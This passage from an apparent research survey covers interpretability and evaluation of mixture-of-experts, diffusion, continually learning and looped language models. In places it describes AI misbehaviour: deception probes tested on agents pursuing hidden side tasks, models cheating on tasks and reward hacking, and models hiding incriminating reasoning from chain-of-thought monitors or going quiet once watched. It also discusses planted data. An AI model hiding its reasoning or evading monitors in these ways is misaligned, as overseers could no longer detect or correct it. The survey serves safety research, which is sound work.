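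The weights change smoothly with x, but the set of selected experts changes abruptly. If a tiny change in x moves the ninth-ranked expert into eighth place, it replaces the expert that was there, and the output jumps.

### Tools that read between the layers

A probe or sparse autoencoder on the residual stream does not depend on how the previous layer computed its update, which is also why the tuned lens worked on Mamba. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of sparse autoencoders from the team that makes the Qwen models, needed little change for mixture-of-experts models. The team used the same training procedure for two of these models as for five dense models, in which every token uses all the weights. It trained a separate autoencoder for every layer of each model. The only difference for the mixture-of-experts models was an extra set of autoencoders, four times as wide, to capture finer detail.

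Deception probes also work on a much larger mixture-of-experts model. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contained a knowing falsehood. They tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary job and, in some runs, a hidden side task. On Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters per token, the best probe detected steps towards the side task with an AUROC of 0.987. The best monitor that read the agent's actions as text, without its reasoning, reached 0.977. The probes read activations from six layers and use no information about which experts ran.

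Qwen3.5 models are hybrids too, so this is also some evidence that lie detectors on the residual stream work in a large model with mostly recurrent layers. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues told the agents to pursue the side task, which is easier to arrange than deception that arises without instruction.

### Are experts easier to interpret?

Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model processes only some of the tokens, so it may have fewer concepts to store than a dense MLP and could have a separate neuron for more of them.

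In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared neurons in mixture-of-experts and dense models, using 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they picked the few neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without it, and trained a probe to detect the concept from those neurons alone. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often did nearly as well as a larger group, while dense models usually needed several. This advantage grew as models used a smaller fraction of their experts. It was larger in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128 experts, than in Mixtral-8x7B, which selects 2 of 8.

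The comparison favours experts somewhat. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any layer of a dense model and from any expert in any layer of a mixture-of-experts model, so experts had many more chances to produce a clean neuron by luck. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had already sent to it.

Another measurement supports the same conclusion. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looked for neurons that respond to particular two-word phrases. In dense models, the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never contained the phrase. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, it contained the phrase in about 20% of cases. The difference may only reflect the model's larger number of neurons, but it still helps researchers who want to find a neuron for a given concept.

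Herbst and colleagues go further and label whole experts. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each expert from the 20 passages where that expert changed the residual stream most. A second language model used the description to distinguish passages where the expert was active from passages where it wasn't. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) One expert in OLMoE, a small open model, closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

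Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) come close to the opposite conclusion in *RouterInterp*. For each expert, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would select it, and sorted these features by meaning into about 50 clusters. On average, an expert's features fell into about 11 clusters, both in OLMoE and in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The features of an expert with a single subject would all fall into one cluster, and randomly chosen features would fall into about 17. One expert handled both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

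Lasy and colleagues also retested the labelling method from *The Expert Strikes Back* under stricter conditions, where its F1 was 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b. Much of the difference from the original result comes from the test itself. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a scorer that always answers "active" would get 0.67. Lasy and colleagues made 15% of the examples positive, so the same scorer would get 0.26. They also took positive examples from any passage where the router selected the expert, instead of only those where the expert had its strongest effect. Their own method, which builds a description from many features, scored 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b.

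The two papers mostly seem to describe experts at different levels of activity. An expert tends to do one recognisable thing when it is most active and many other things the rest of the time. Shabalin and Piotrowski similarly found that the strongest activations of individual neurons in a dense model were about as easy to interpret as learned features, but the neurons' full range of activations was not. An auditor therefore can't conclude from the label "closes LaTeX brackets" that an expert has no role in, say, deception.

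Training may encourage this mixing. Developers usually penalise a model for using some experts far more than others, so the router has to spread even a small batch of text on one subject across all of them. Unrelated subjects also rarely come up together, so they can share an expert without much interference.

The router's choices are still useful to other tools. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) trained a small sparse dictionary for each expert in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B and used the model's own router to select the dictionaries for each token. These dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs. An equally large set, assigned by an expert's rank in the router's scores instead of its identity, explained 48.1%. Some of the gain is automatic, because each expert can write to at most a quarter of the residual stream's dimensions. Bistras and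 Johnson have not yet tested whether people can understand the resulting features.

### Tracing a path through the experts

Sparsity causes more trouble for methods that follow information from layer to layer. In each layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the router can choose from about 1.4 trillion sets of eight experts, and the number of possible routes through all 30 layers has 365 digits.

The difficulty is smaller than that number implies. Each layer adds its experts' outputs together, so a researcher can study the 128 experts one at a time instead of every possible set of eight. Combinations matter mainly between layers, because each router's input is a sum that includes the outputs of earlier experts.

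The discrete choice is a more immediate problem. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured its effect on integrated gradients, a method that divides the model's output score among the input tokens. The method moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up how sensitive the score is to each token at each step. The tokens' shares should sum to the total change in the score. On OLMoE, when the router made a new selection at every step, the median error was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the selection to the one the router made for the real input, the median error with 200 steps fell to 17%.

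Suppose the router swaps one expert for another halfway along. The score jumps from 0 to 10 at that point and is flat everywhere else. The sensitivity is zero at every step, so the method accounts for none of the change. As with relevance propagation on Mamba, the method runs without an error message, and only checking the total reveals the mistake. The shares were still of some use, since deleting tokens in order of their shares beat a random order for 91% of the outputs tested.

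Attribution graphs, the best-known method for tracing circuits, need a similar fix. The original method, from *Circuit Tracing*, replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate them, and maps how their features affect one another on a single prompt. To make this possible, the method holds every nonlinear step at the value it had on that prompt, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. In a mixture-of-experts model, the researcher has to hold the router's selection fixed as well. The graph then describes only one route, so it can't show what would happen if an intervention sent the token to different experts.

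In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) accepted the same limit when they tested whether a fact depends on a single expert. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, which made the model less likely to complete the fact correctly, and then restored one expert's contribution from a clean run. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring one expert in layer 44 produced 51% of the recovery that came from restoring the layer's entire expert block. The other active experts recovered almost nothing on average. In Mixtral, the selected expert recovered less than its partner, and only the selected pair stood out from other pairs. Restoring a whole layer would have shown a recovery in both models and missed this difference. Even in Qwen3, restoring the one expert never made the correct answer the model's top prediction.

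Shabalin and Piotrowski drew graphs through all the layers of Gemma 4 26B-A4B for 23 short prompts, using neurons in place of transcoder features. The top two routed experts in a layer usually carried more than half of the routed experts' influence. So although trillions of combinations are possible, only a handful of routed experts had much influence on any one prompt. But in most layers the shared expert, which runs on every token like a dense MLP, had about as much influence as all the routed experts combined, or more. In similar graphs for two Qwen models, the shared expert's neurons mostly responded to several unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these results preliminary.

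The evidence so far suggests that sparsity makes it easier to explain what a model did on one prompt but harder to be confident about what it will do on untested prompts. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the average routed expert handles one token in sixteen, so a small set of prompts may barely use some experts. If a dangerous behaviour depended on those experts, graphs from other prompts would not reveal it. Dense models also have rarely active neurons, so they have the same problem to a lesser degree.

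Another option is to build a model whose routes are easier to audit. In *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) give the routers a small record that the experts cannot read. Each layer updates the record, and an auditor can calculate exactly how much each update contributed to a later selection. This adds less than 1% to the computation. Removing the record's effect changed the selected experts in 88% of decisions in one model and 70% in another, which shows that the routers came to rely on it. But the routers also read the ordinary residual stream, and the record doesn't account for that influence.

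### How long the tools took

Researchers quickly adapted the tools that read the residual stream. DeepSeek released its mixture-of-experts model R1 in January 2025, and in February *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) reported results from sparse autoencoders on R1's activations.

Circuit tools took longer to reach mixture-of-experts models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library for attribution graphs on 29 May 2025. According to Neuronpedia, which hosts a viewer for the graphs, the library at first supported two small dense models. Its documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, now lists one mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-20b, among otherwise dense models. Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023, and Lu and colleagues published their tracing of its experts two and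 a half years later, in June 2026. The use of experts doesn't fully explain this delay, since attribution graphs were new for dense models as well.

Most research on what happens inside the experts has so far studied brackets, facts and word endings. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced something closer to a safety problem, the distress a model expresses when a user keeps rejecting its answers, but they did so in a dense model, Gemma 3 27B. By reversing and amplifying the output of 41 neurons, they cut the share of conversations with marked distress from 66% to 31%.

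The largest models are also still too big for many researchers to run. Herbst and colleagues left out DeepSeek-V3 and others of its size because they did not have enough GPU memory. Sparsity reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token might need any of the experts. A company can spread the cost of that memory over thousands of simultaneous users, but a university lab with a few hundred prompts still has to load the whole model.

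## Running evaluations on diffusion models and on models that keep learning

Hua expected black-box evaluations, which need only inputs and outputs, to work without modification on very different AI systems. But most evaluation pipelines do more than send prompts and read replies, and some of their steps depend on how a model produces text. Running evaluations on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once, shows which steps those are. Models that keep learning after release cause a different problem. The evaluation can run correctly, but the version it tested may no longer be in use a month later.

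### The parts of an evaluation pipeline

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) describes a platform that turns a written safety policy into adversarial prompts, sends them to a model and has an AI rater score the answers. Contreras checked the rater against human judgments, then tested 20 commercial models, whose average safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. The same platform could test a diffusion model through the model's public interface.

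The tester must also choose sampling settings, such as the temperature (how random the model's choices are) and the number of attempts per prompt. Every text generator has settings, but which ones it has depends on its design.

Many multiple-choice tests don't ask the model to write anything. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) gives a typical scoring rule. With z_c for the score that the model gives to answer label c as the next token, the rule is:

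p(c) = exp(z_c) / (sum of exp(z) over all the valid labels)

The label with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. This avoids random variation and the need to extract an answer from a paragraph of text, but it requires access to token scores. These scores need careful interpretation even with ordinary transformers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that if a tester changes the text before a fixed answer, the resulting score is for an answer the model did not give in that context.

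Since a low score is only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, evaluators sometimes fine-tune the model on similar tasks and test it again. They may also have a grader read the chain of thought, for example to check whether the model identified the task as a possible test. They assume that the company will deploy the same weights they tested.

| Step | Are inputs and outputs enough? | What else it needs |
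|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Yes | |
| Sampling answers | Yes | Suitable settings |
| Grading the answer's text | Yes | |
| Scoring by token probability | No | Token scores from the model |
| Fine-tuning to draw out ability | No | Weights, or a service that trains them |
| Grading the chain of thought | Only if the output includes it | Reasoning that a reader can follow |
| Applying the result to the product | No | Weights and memory that stay the same |

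### How a diffusion language model writes

In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained iLLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. For each training text, the software picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The network then predicts the hidden tokens. It is a transformer whose attention runs in both directions, so it can use the tokens after a hidden token as well as those before it.

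To generate text, the software adds a block of blanks after the prompt. Suppose a user asks where the keys are, and the block has six positions. On the first pass, the network predicts a token for every position but is confident only about "The" at the start and "cabinet" at the end. The software keeps those two and leaves the other four blank. On the second pass, the network has both words as input and adds "keys" and "are". A third pass completes "The keys are in the cabinet". If the block contains no end marker, the software adds another block and repeats the process.

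Google made DiffusionGemma by fine-tuning Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the mixture-of-experts model described above (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026). DiffusionGemma starts with 256 random tokens instead of blanks. After each pass, it keeps the predictions with the least uncertainty and replaces the rest with new random tokens. A token kept on one pass can still change on the next. The network also receives a vector for each position that summarises its previous predictions there.

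The main attraction of diffusion models is speed. DiffusionGemma produces roughly 1,500 tokens a second on one GPU, about seven times as many as the original model writing one token at a time. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports 1,068 tokens a second for Mercury 3, a commercial model already used for customer support and tutoring.

### Scoring without a left-to-right probability

An ordinary language model gives an exact probability for any answer. The tester multiplies the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. One pass through the network produces all of these probabilities.

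A masked diffusion model can fill in the tokens of an answer in many orders. For a two-token answer, filling in the first token first might give probabilities of 0.5 and then 0.8, which multiply to 0.4. Starting with the second token might give 0.2 and then 0.5, which multiply to 0.1. A perfectly consistent model would give the same product both ways, but training does not guarantee this. If the software chose the order at random, the model would produce the answer with probability 0.25, the average of the two products.

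An answer with ten tokens has 3,628,800 possible orders, so nobody calculates that average directly. The training objective instead gives a lower bound by averaging the logarithms of the products. In the example, the bound is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, which is below the true 0.25 because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. For longer answers, the tester estimates the bound itself by hiding random sets of tokens and averaging the results.

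For multiple-choice tests, Nie and colleagues used a different number. They start with the whole candidate answer hidden, reveal the answer token to which the model gives the highest probability, and repeat, adding up the log probabilities. In the example, this rule starts with the first token and gives 0.4. They state that this is not an estimate of likelihood. They chose it because it raised the score from 74.3 to 76.6 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and from 60.2 to 60.8 on a set of science questions.

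The weights were the same in both cases. On HellaSwag, changing the rule closed about half of the gap between iLLaDA and Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary model that scored 79.0. If the questions had been about pathogens, the choice of rule could have affected which model seemed more dangerous. Evaluators can often avoid the problem by asking for a single letter, because an answer with one hidden token has only one possible order. They can also let the model write freely and grade the text.

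### Denoising steps and other settings

Diffusion models have a setting that ordinary models don't, the number of denoising steps. DiffusionGemma's developers recommend a maximum of 48 steps per block, and the software usually stops after about 12 because the predictions have settled. Using fewer steps makes the output faster but worse. Earlier in training, the model often fell into repetitive loops with a maximum of 48 steps, and its results kept improving up to 192. A tester who used only the 48-step limit would have badly underestimated that version.

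The order in which the software accepts tokens can matter even more. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the diffusion model Dream-7B on 800 school maths problems, with one token filled in at each of 128 steps. The model got 8% right when the software chose positions at random. Starting with the positions where the model was most certain raised accuracy to 56% or 59%, depending on how the software measured certainty.

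DiffusionGemma can also write from left to right with the same weights. In this mode it scored 84.2% on problems from a 2026 maths competition, compared with 69.1% in diffusion mode, and 79.8% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 73.2%. Anyone can download the weights and choose the slower, stronger mode, so tests of dangerous capabilities should use the strongest settings the evaluators can find. Tests of how the model behaves towards customers should use the settings that customers get, including any reduced number of steps the provider uses when its servers are busy.

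Fine-tuning can change the result even more than the settings. The released DiffusionGemma solved none of the Sudoku puzzles in one test. After its developers trained a small set of additional weights on example puzzles, it solved 84.4%, and the average number of denoising steps fell from 41 to 11. The original score was therefore a poor measure of what the model could learn to do with modest effort.

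This kind of elicitation works on diffusion models but needs different training code. The Sudoku training combined the usual next-token objective with an objective for recovering a block from noise, and Google published the tools for it. Reinforcement learning needs more adjustment because many methods use the exact probability of the model's own answer. Researchers have developed versions of these methods for masked diffusion models, though Nie and colleagues had not yet applied them to iLLaDA.

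### Reasoning written out of order

Evaluators sometimes ask for an answer first and an explanation afterwards, to see what a model can do without written reasoning. This works on an ordinary model because it can't use words it hasn't written yet. DiffusionGemma's developers gave DiffusionGemma and the original Gemma the problem 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and asked for the answer first. The original Gemma wrote −1, worked through the steps and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma's first guess was also −1, but it filled in the reasoning at the same time and had changed the answer to −25 by the time the text was finished.

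The instruction "answer first" therefore no longer stops the model from using written reasoning. The prompt, the reply and the grader work as before, but the test measures a different ability.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found a case where part of the model's reasoning disappeared from its output. They asked the model to continue a sequence of numbers in which each term depended on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In successful attempts, the model often wrote the 3, used it to work out the next terms and then replaced it with "Gold". A grader who read only the finished text would not see the 3 that the later terms depended on.

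An evaluator can save the intermediate drafts, about 12 versions of each block if the model takes 12 steps. The drafts could still leave out information, because the model also passes vectors from one step to the next. To test how much these vectors mattered, Engels and colleagues limited them to information about tokens with a probability above 3%, and the model's performance on maths, science and coding tests did not fall. More than 85% of those tokens were the same as, or similar to, tokens at or near the same position in the final text. A log of the likely tokens at each step would therefore preserve most of what the model passes on, though a grader would need a new way to present it to a reader.

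Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma's finished text was still useful for monitoring, with CoT monitorability similar to Gemma 4's. This may be partly because the test answers spanned many blocks, which the model writes in order. A model with much larger blocks could do more of its reasoning out of order.

### Sparse autoencoders on diffusion models

Evaluators who have the weights can also read a model's activations. In DLM-Scope, Wang and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders work for this on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and compared them with two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. They trained autoencoders with about 16,000 features on the residual stream at six layers of each model.

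They had to make two choices that don't arise with ordinary models. At any step, some positions are hidden and others are visible, so they trained separate autoencoders for each kind. Generation also takes many steps, so to steer with a feature, they added its direction at every step.

An autoencoder can be tested by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measuring how much worse the model predicts. This usually increases the error in ordinary models, but some very sparse autoencoders reduced it in the early layers of both diffusion models. Perhaps they filter out noise from the hidden positions, but this test alone can't confirm that. The features varied in quality, as they do in ordinary models. A second language model could predict perfectly where a feature for the letters "ht" would be active, but was right only 29% of the time for a feature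 it had labelled as the letter "e".

For steering, Wang and colleagues had the models continue neutral openings, such as "Research suggests that", for 30 tokens. They then calculated a score:

S = C + 0.3 P

C is the increase in how strongly the text expresses the chosen concept. P is the relative fall in perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is, so it is negative when steering makes the writing less fluent. Higher scores are better:

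| Layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B, trained on hidden positions | Dream-7B, trained on visible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Dream had the best score at every layer except 14. Wang and colleagues say diffusion models typically have a two- to tenfold advantage in deep layers. For this pair, the best score at layer 23 was only 1.6 times Qwen's, and at layer 27 Qwen's score was negative, so a ratio has no meaning. Part of the advantage may also come from repetition. The software pushes every position in Dream towards the concept up to 30 times over 30 denoising steps, but steers an ordinary model in a single left-to-right pass. The concepts were topics such as audio equipment and upper and lower limits, so the results don't show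 that steering a diffusion model towards honesty would work.

Still, the autoencoders needed only modest changes, which is encouraging given Barez and colleagues' doubts about diffusion models. More specialised tools may follow. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on whole sequences of denoising steps from image generators, so that a feature can show when a concept appeared in the image.

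DLM-Scope also tested whether a tool still works after the model's weights change. Autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, except at layer 27, where steering had worked best.

### When the weights change after the test

Most language models stay fixed between releases, partly because training on new material tends to damage what a model already knows. Researchers are trying to overcome this. In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights on the input it is currently processing. In continual learning, it keeps the updates and builds on them in later tasks. If θ_0 stands for the weights at release and u_1, u_2 and so on for the updates, then after n updates the weights are:

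θ_n = θ_0 + u_1 + … + u_n

A pre-release test measures the model with its initial weights, θ_0. Later updates depend on material the model had not processed when it was tested, so the test result puts no limit on them. If every customer's copy learns separately, the provider soon has a different model for each customer.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour because someone feeds it harmful data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training. Experiments with ordinary fine-tuning support the second concern. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that models can lose their safety training even when the new data are harmless. *SafeAnchor* (2026) adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to several subjects in turn and measured its safety after each. With a standard fine-tuning method, the safety score fell by 47.8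 points. The paper's own method kept about 93% of the original score.

The two papers differ on the best remedy. *Unforgotten Safety* got its best results with DER, an established continual-learning method that replays stored examples. *SafeAnchor* found that two other continual-learning methods did worse than methods designed specifically to protect safety. In both, researchers deliberately fine-tuned small and fairly old models, so the results don't show how quickly a current model would drift through small updates in normal use.

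Even updates meant to improve safety can undo earlier safety improvements. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), researchers trained Llama-2-7B to reduce toxic language, then bias, then harmful answers. None of the training strategies preserved all the earlier improvements while adding new ones. The researchers measured forgetting as the score on each risk after the later patches minus the score immediately after its own patch. Repeated tests need to record both scores, because a company that tests only the behaviour it has just changed could miss damage elsewhere.

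An attacker could also wait until the test is over to manipulate the model. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) notes that a model that absorbs new information quickly would be easier to push towards false or harmful beliefs with planted data. Evaluators could test how the model learns as well as what it currently does. Before release, they could run copies through months of simulated use, some of it hostile, and test each copy along the way.

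A model that learns from its inputs may learn from the test, so evaluators should test a copy of the model and then delete the copy. On analog chips, the copy may not be exact. Frequent tests also have to be small, so they miss rare failures. If a model passes all 300 prompts in a weekly check, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate on such prompts is below about 1%.

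*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is "loss of certification" rather than computing time. A released model's benchmark results, safety reviews and any outside approval all apply to one particular set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the file its developer shipped, which would satisfy a check that compares files. But if the running model has learned anything, its behaviour has changed, so an unchanged file does not show that the old safety review still applies.

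A system with fixed weights can have the same problem if it keeps a long-lived memory. Hybrid models seem to carry personas and style instructions mainly in their recurrent state, and most tests start with that state empty. If a product saved the state between conversations, evaluators would have to test the product with states taken from real or simulated use.

### A test that runs may not predict behaviour

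Hua's claim is right for the simplest tests. A diffusion model can respond to a prompt about nerve agents, and a grader can read the reply. Fine-tuning, scores based on token probabilities, and some uses of the chain of thought need modification. The larger uncertainty, which Hua also acknowledged, is whether the same score predicts the same behaviour.

An evaluation can run successfully on a diffusion model and still reveal little. Engels and colleagues tested whether a monitor could recognise misbehaviour from the model's output, but DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so the monitor had nothing to detect. The result doesn't show whether the model is better behaved than Gemma 4 or whether a scenario designed for ordinary models simply did not elicit misbehaviour.

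DiffusionGemma would be a good model for studying this question, because the same weights can generate text either left to right or by diffusion. The published comparison of the two modes covers maths, science, coding, following instructions and customer-service tasks. Researchers could add short tests of refusal and deception, run them in both modes, and then give the model long agent tasks with real opportunities to misbehave. If the short tests predicted its conduct in left-to-right mode but not in diffusion mode, the difference in how it generates text would be the most likely reason.

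## Looped transformers and reasoning that is not written down

DiffusionGemma did part of its reasoning out of order, but most of that reasoning still passed through text that a monitor could save. A looped transformer repeats its layers before it writes each token, so its chain of thought (CoT) may contain less of the reasoning behind an answer. Researchers began studying the question seriously in September 2026, after news reports that OpenAI had used looping in its frontier model GPT-6 Astra.

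### Why reading the chain of thought works

A transformer with 48 layers can take only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to produce a token. Attention doesn't remove this limit, because when layer 10 processes a new token, it can use what the earlier tokens' vectors contained when they reached layer 10, but nothing that layers 11 to 48 then computed from them. Results from the later layers can return to the earlier ones only when the model writes a token and then reads it.

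A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 holds at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers has room for 32,768 bits. If a task takes several hundred steps and each step needs the result of the one before, the model has to write intermediate results into its text.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for CoT monitoring on this limit. It is a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It argues that a model might reveal its reasoning either because it can't do the task otherwise or because it tends to think out loud. The first reason gives more protection, because a model that only tends to write its thoughts down might stop if training penalised long answers or if it learned that someone was reading.

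Even when a model has to write, the argument shows only that some of the information it uses must be in the text. People can usually understand that text because pretraining on human writing taught the model to use words roughly as people do. Heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could weaken this habit. A model could also write down the harmless steps and keep the incriminating ones in its activations. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms need long reasoning. Planning undetected sabotage probably does, but leaking a password the model already has takes very little reasoning.

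Monitoring a model's chain of thought (CoT) has worked fairly well in practice. Models that cheat on a task often write something like "Let's hack" first. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read the CoT did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and models that thought for longer were usually easier to monitor. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites experiments on tasks that models could do well only with written reasoning. The models struggled when researchers asked them to evade a monitor without doing worse on these tasks.

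Korbak and colleagues warned that new architectures could remove this written reasoning, because models that reason in continuous vectors "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". They asked developers to consider monitorability before adopting such a design and to explain the decision in the system card, the document a company publishes with a model. Six months later, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, took a firmer position. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need the chain of thought for serial reasoning, until interpretability can offer similar insight.

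### Using the same layers more than once

The effective depth of a looped transformer is the number of layers a token's vector passes through before the model produces the next token, counting repeats:

L_eff = L_fixed + T × L_loop

L_fixed is the number of layers that run once, L_loop is the number that repeat, and T is the number of loops. Ouro-2.6B, an open model from ByteDance, repeats all 48 of its layers, so L_fixed is 0 and L_loop is 48. It runs four loops by default, which gives an effective depth of 4 × 48 = 192. Running eight loops raises the depth to 384 with the same weights.

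Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, has four looped layers between two layers at the start and two at the end that run only once. With 32 loops, its effective depth is 4 + 32 × 4 = 132 layers. Its developers varied the number of loops during training so that whoever runs the model can choose how many to use.

Developers like looping because it saves the memory that extra layers would take up, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures. Each pass still takes as much arithmetic as a new set of layers and needs its own stored keys and values. Raschka also describes experiments in which looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step maths. The improvement is worrying for monitoring, because the model would otherwise have to do that multi-step work in its text. The commercial case for looping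 is decent too, since in one set of scaling experiments that Raschka covers, it saved about 7% to 18% of training compute with total parameters held equal.

### Counting the steps between readable tokens

Layers are a poor unit for comparing designs, because a designer can put almost any amount of computation into one layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a finer measure, opaque serial depth. They break the model's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each, such as one addition or one multiplication. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so the depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before.

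Adding four numbers has depth two, for example, because a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two results. Adding n numbers has depth log₂ n, rounded up. For a whole network f, the definition is:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

C can be any circuit that computes f, as long as its size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that limit, any function would count as very shallow, because a huge lookup table could store the answer for every possible input. To measure *opaque* depth, the analyst marks the points that people can read, usually the tokens, and finds the longest path between two marked points that doesn't pass through a third.

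Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, the bound on depth is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. That is 11,662 at the model's maximum text length, and doubling the length adds only 20. The smallest Gemma 3 model has a bound of 4,490.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how depth grows in other designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the width of the vectors. The row for looping is based on work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its version of the measure comes next.

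| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Transformer looped k times | k times that of one pass |
| Recurrent network, in general | (L + T) × log D |
| Reasoning in vectors for R steps, with no text | R × L × (log T + log D) |
| Diffusion model that passes on only tokens | That of one pass |
| Long-term memory made of unreadable vectors | No limit |

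They suggest that mixture-of-experts models are shallower than dense ones, because an example with 11 billion active parameters had a depth of 4,096, compared with 8,754 for Gemma 3 12B. But the example had only 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they measured it on a much shorter text, so the mixture-of-experts design may explain little of the difference.

The definition's weak point is that somebody has to decide what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) wrote Redwood's version, in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, mainly to settle this. They count a point in the computation as readable if it meets three conditions. The model must have learned to produce its outputs there from material that people can understand. Developers must not have added new kinds of output or trained the model to use the tokens as a code for other data. Training must also not send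 gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, back through the tokens.

An engineer can check these conditions before training, which helps in deciding whether to build a model at all. Under these conditions, however, a CoT that has degenerated into gibberish still counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because nobody can know before training how legible a model's reasoning will be.

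For an ordinary transformer, Redwood Research gives a rough formula:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

For a model with 48 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, processing a text of 32,768 tokens, each layer contributes 44 + 15 + 17 = 76, so one pass has a depth of 3,648. Four loops bring it to about 14,600, and eight to about 29,200. According to Redwood, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. So a small model with as many layers as Ouro-2.6B could, with eight loops, be deeper than all of them, and it would still be far worse at hidden reasoning than a good frontier model. Depth limits what a network could do between tokens, but it doesn't determine how much of that the network has learned to do.

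A stack of 60 layers that runs twice is about as deep as a stack of 120 that runs once, so looping twice isn't alarming in itself either. But open models have gained depth so slowly that Redwood estimates even a doubling would equal years of ordinary growth. If a model reasoned in vectors for 1,000 steps, its computation would be 1,000 times as deep as that of a single pass.

Some of the measure's results are debatable. Redwood concedes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores too high, because it happens to run a few low-compute operations one after another. The measure also counts DiffusionGemma as deep because the model passes vectors between denoising steps, although Engels and colleagues found that those vectors mostly held information about likely tokens. Redwood welcomes that kind of interpretability work but doubts that it can replace a readable CoT, especially in larger models.

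### Recurrence along the text

The table's row for recurrent networks seems to make Mamba a serious problem, since depth there grows with every token. Mamba turns out to be a mild case. Write b for the new token's contribution, and two of its state updates are s₁ = A₁s₀ + b₁ and s₂ = A₂s₁ + b₂. Substituting the first into the second gives:

s₂ = A₂A₁s₀ + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

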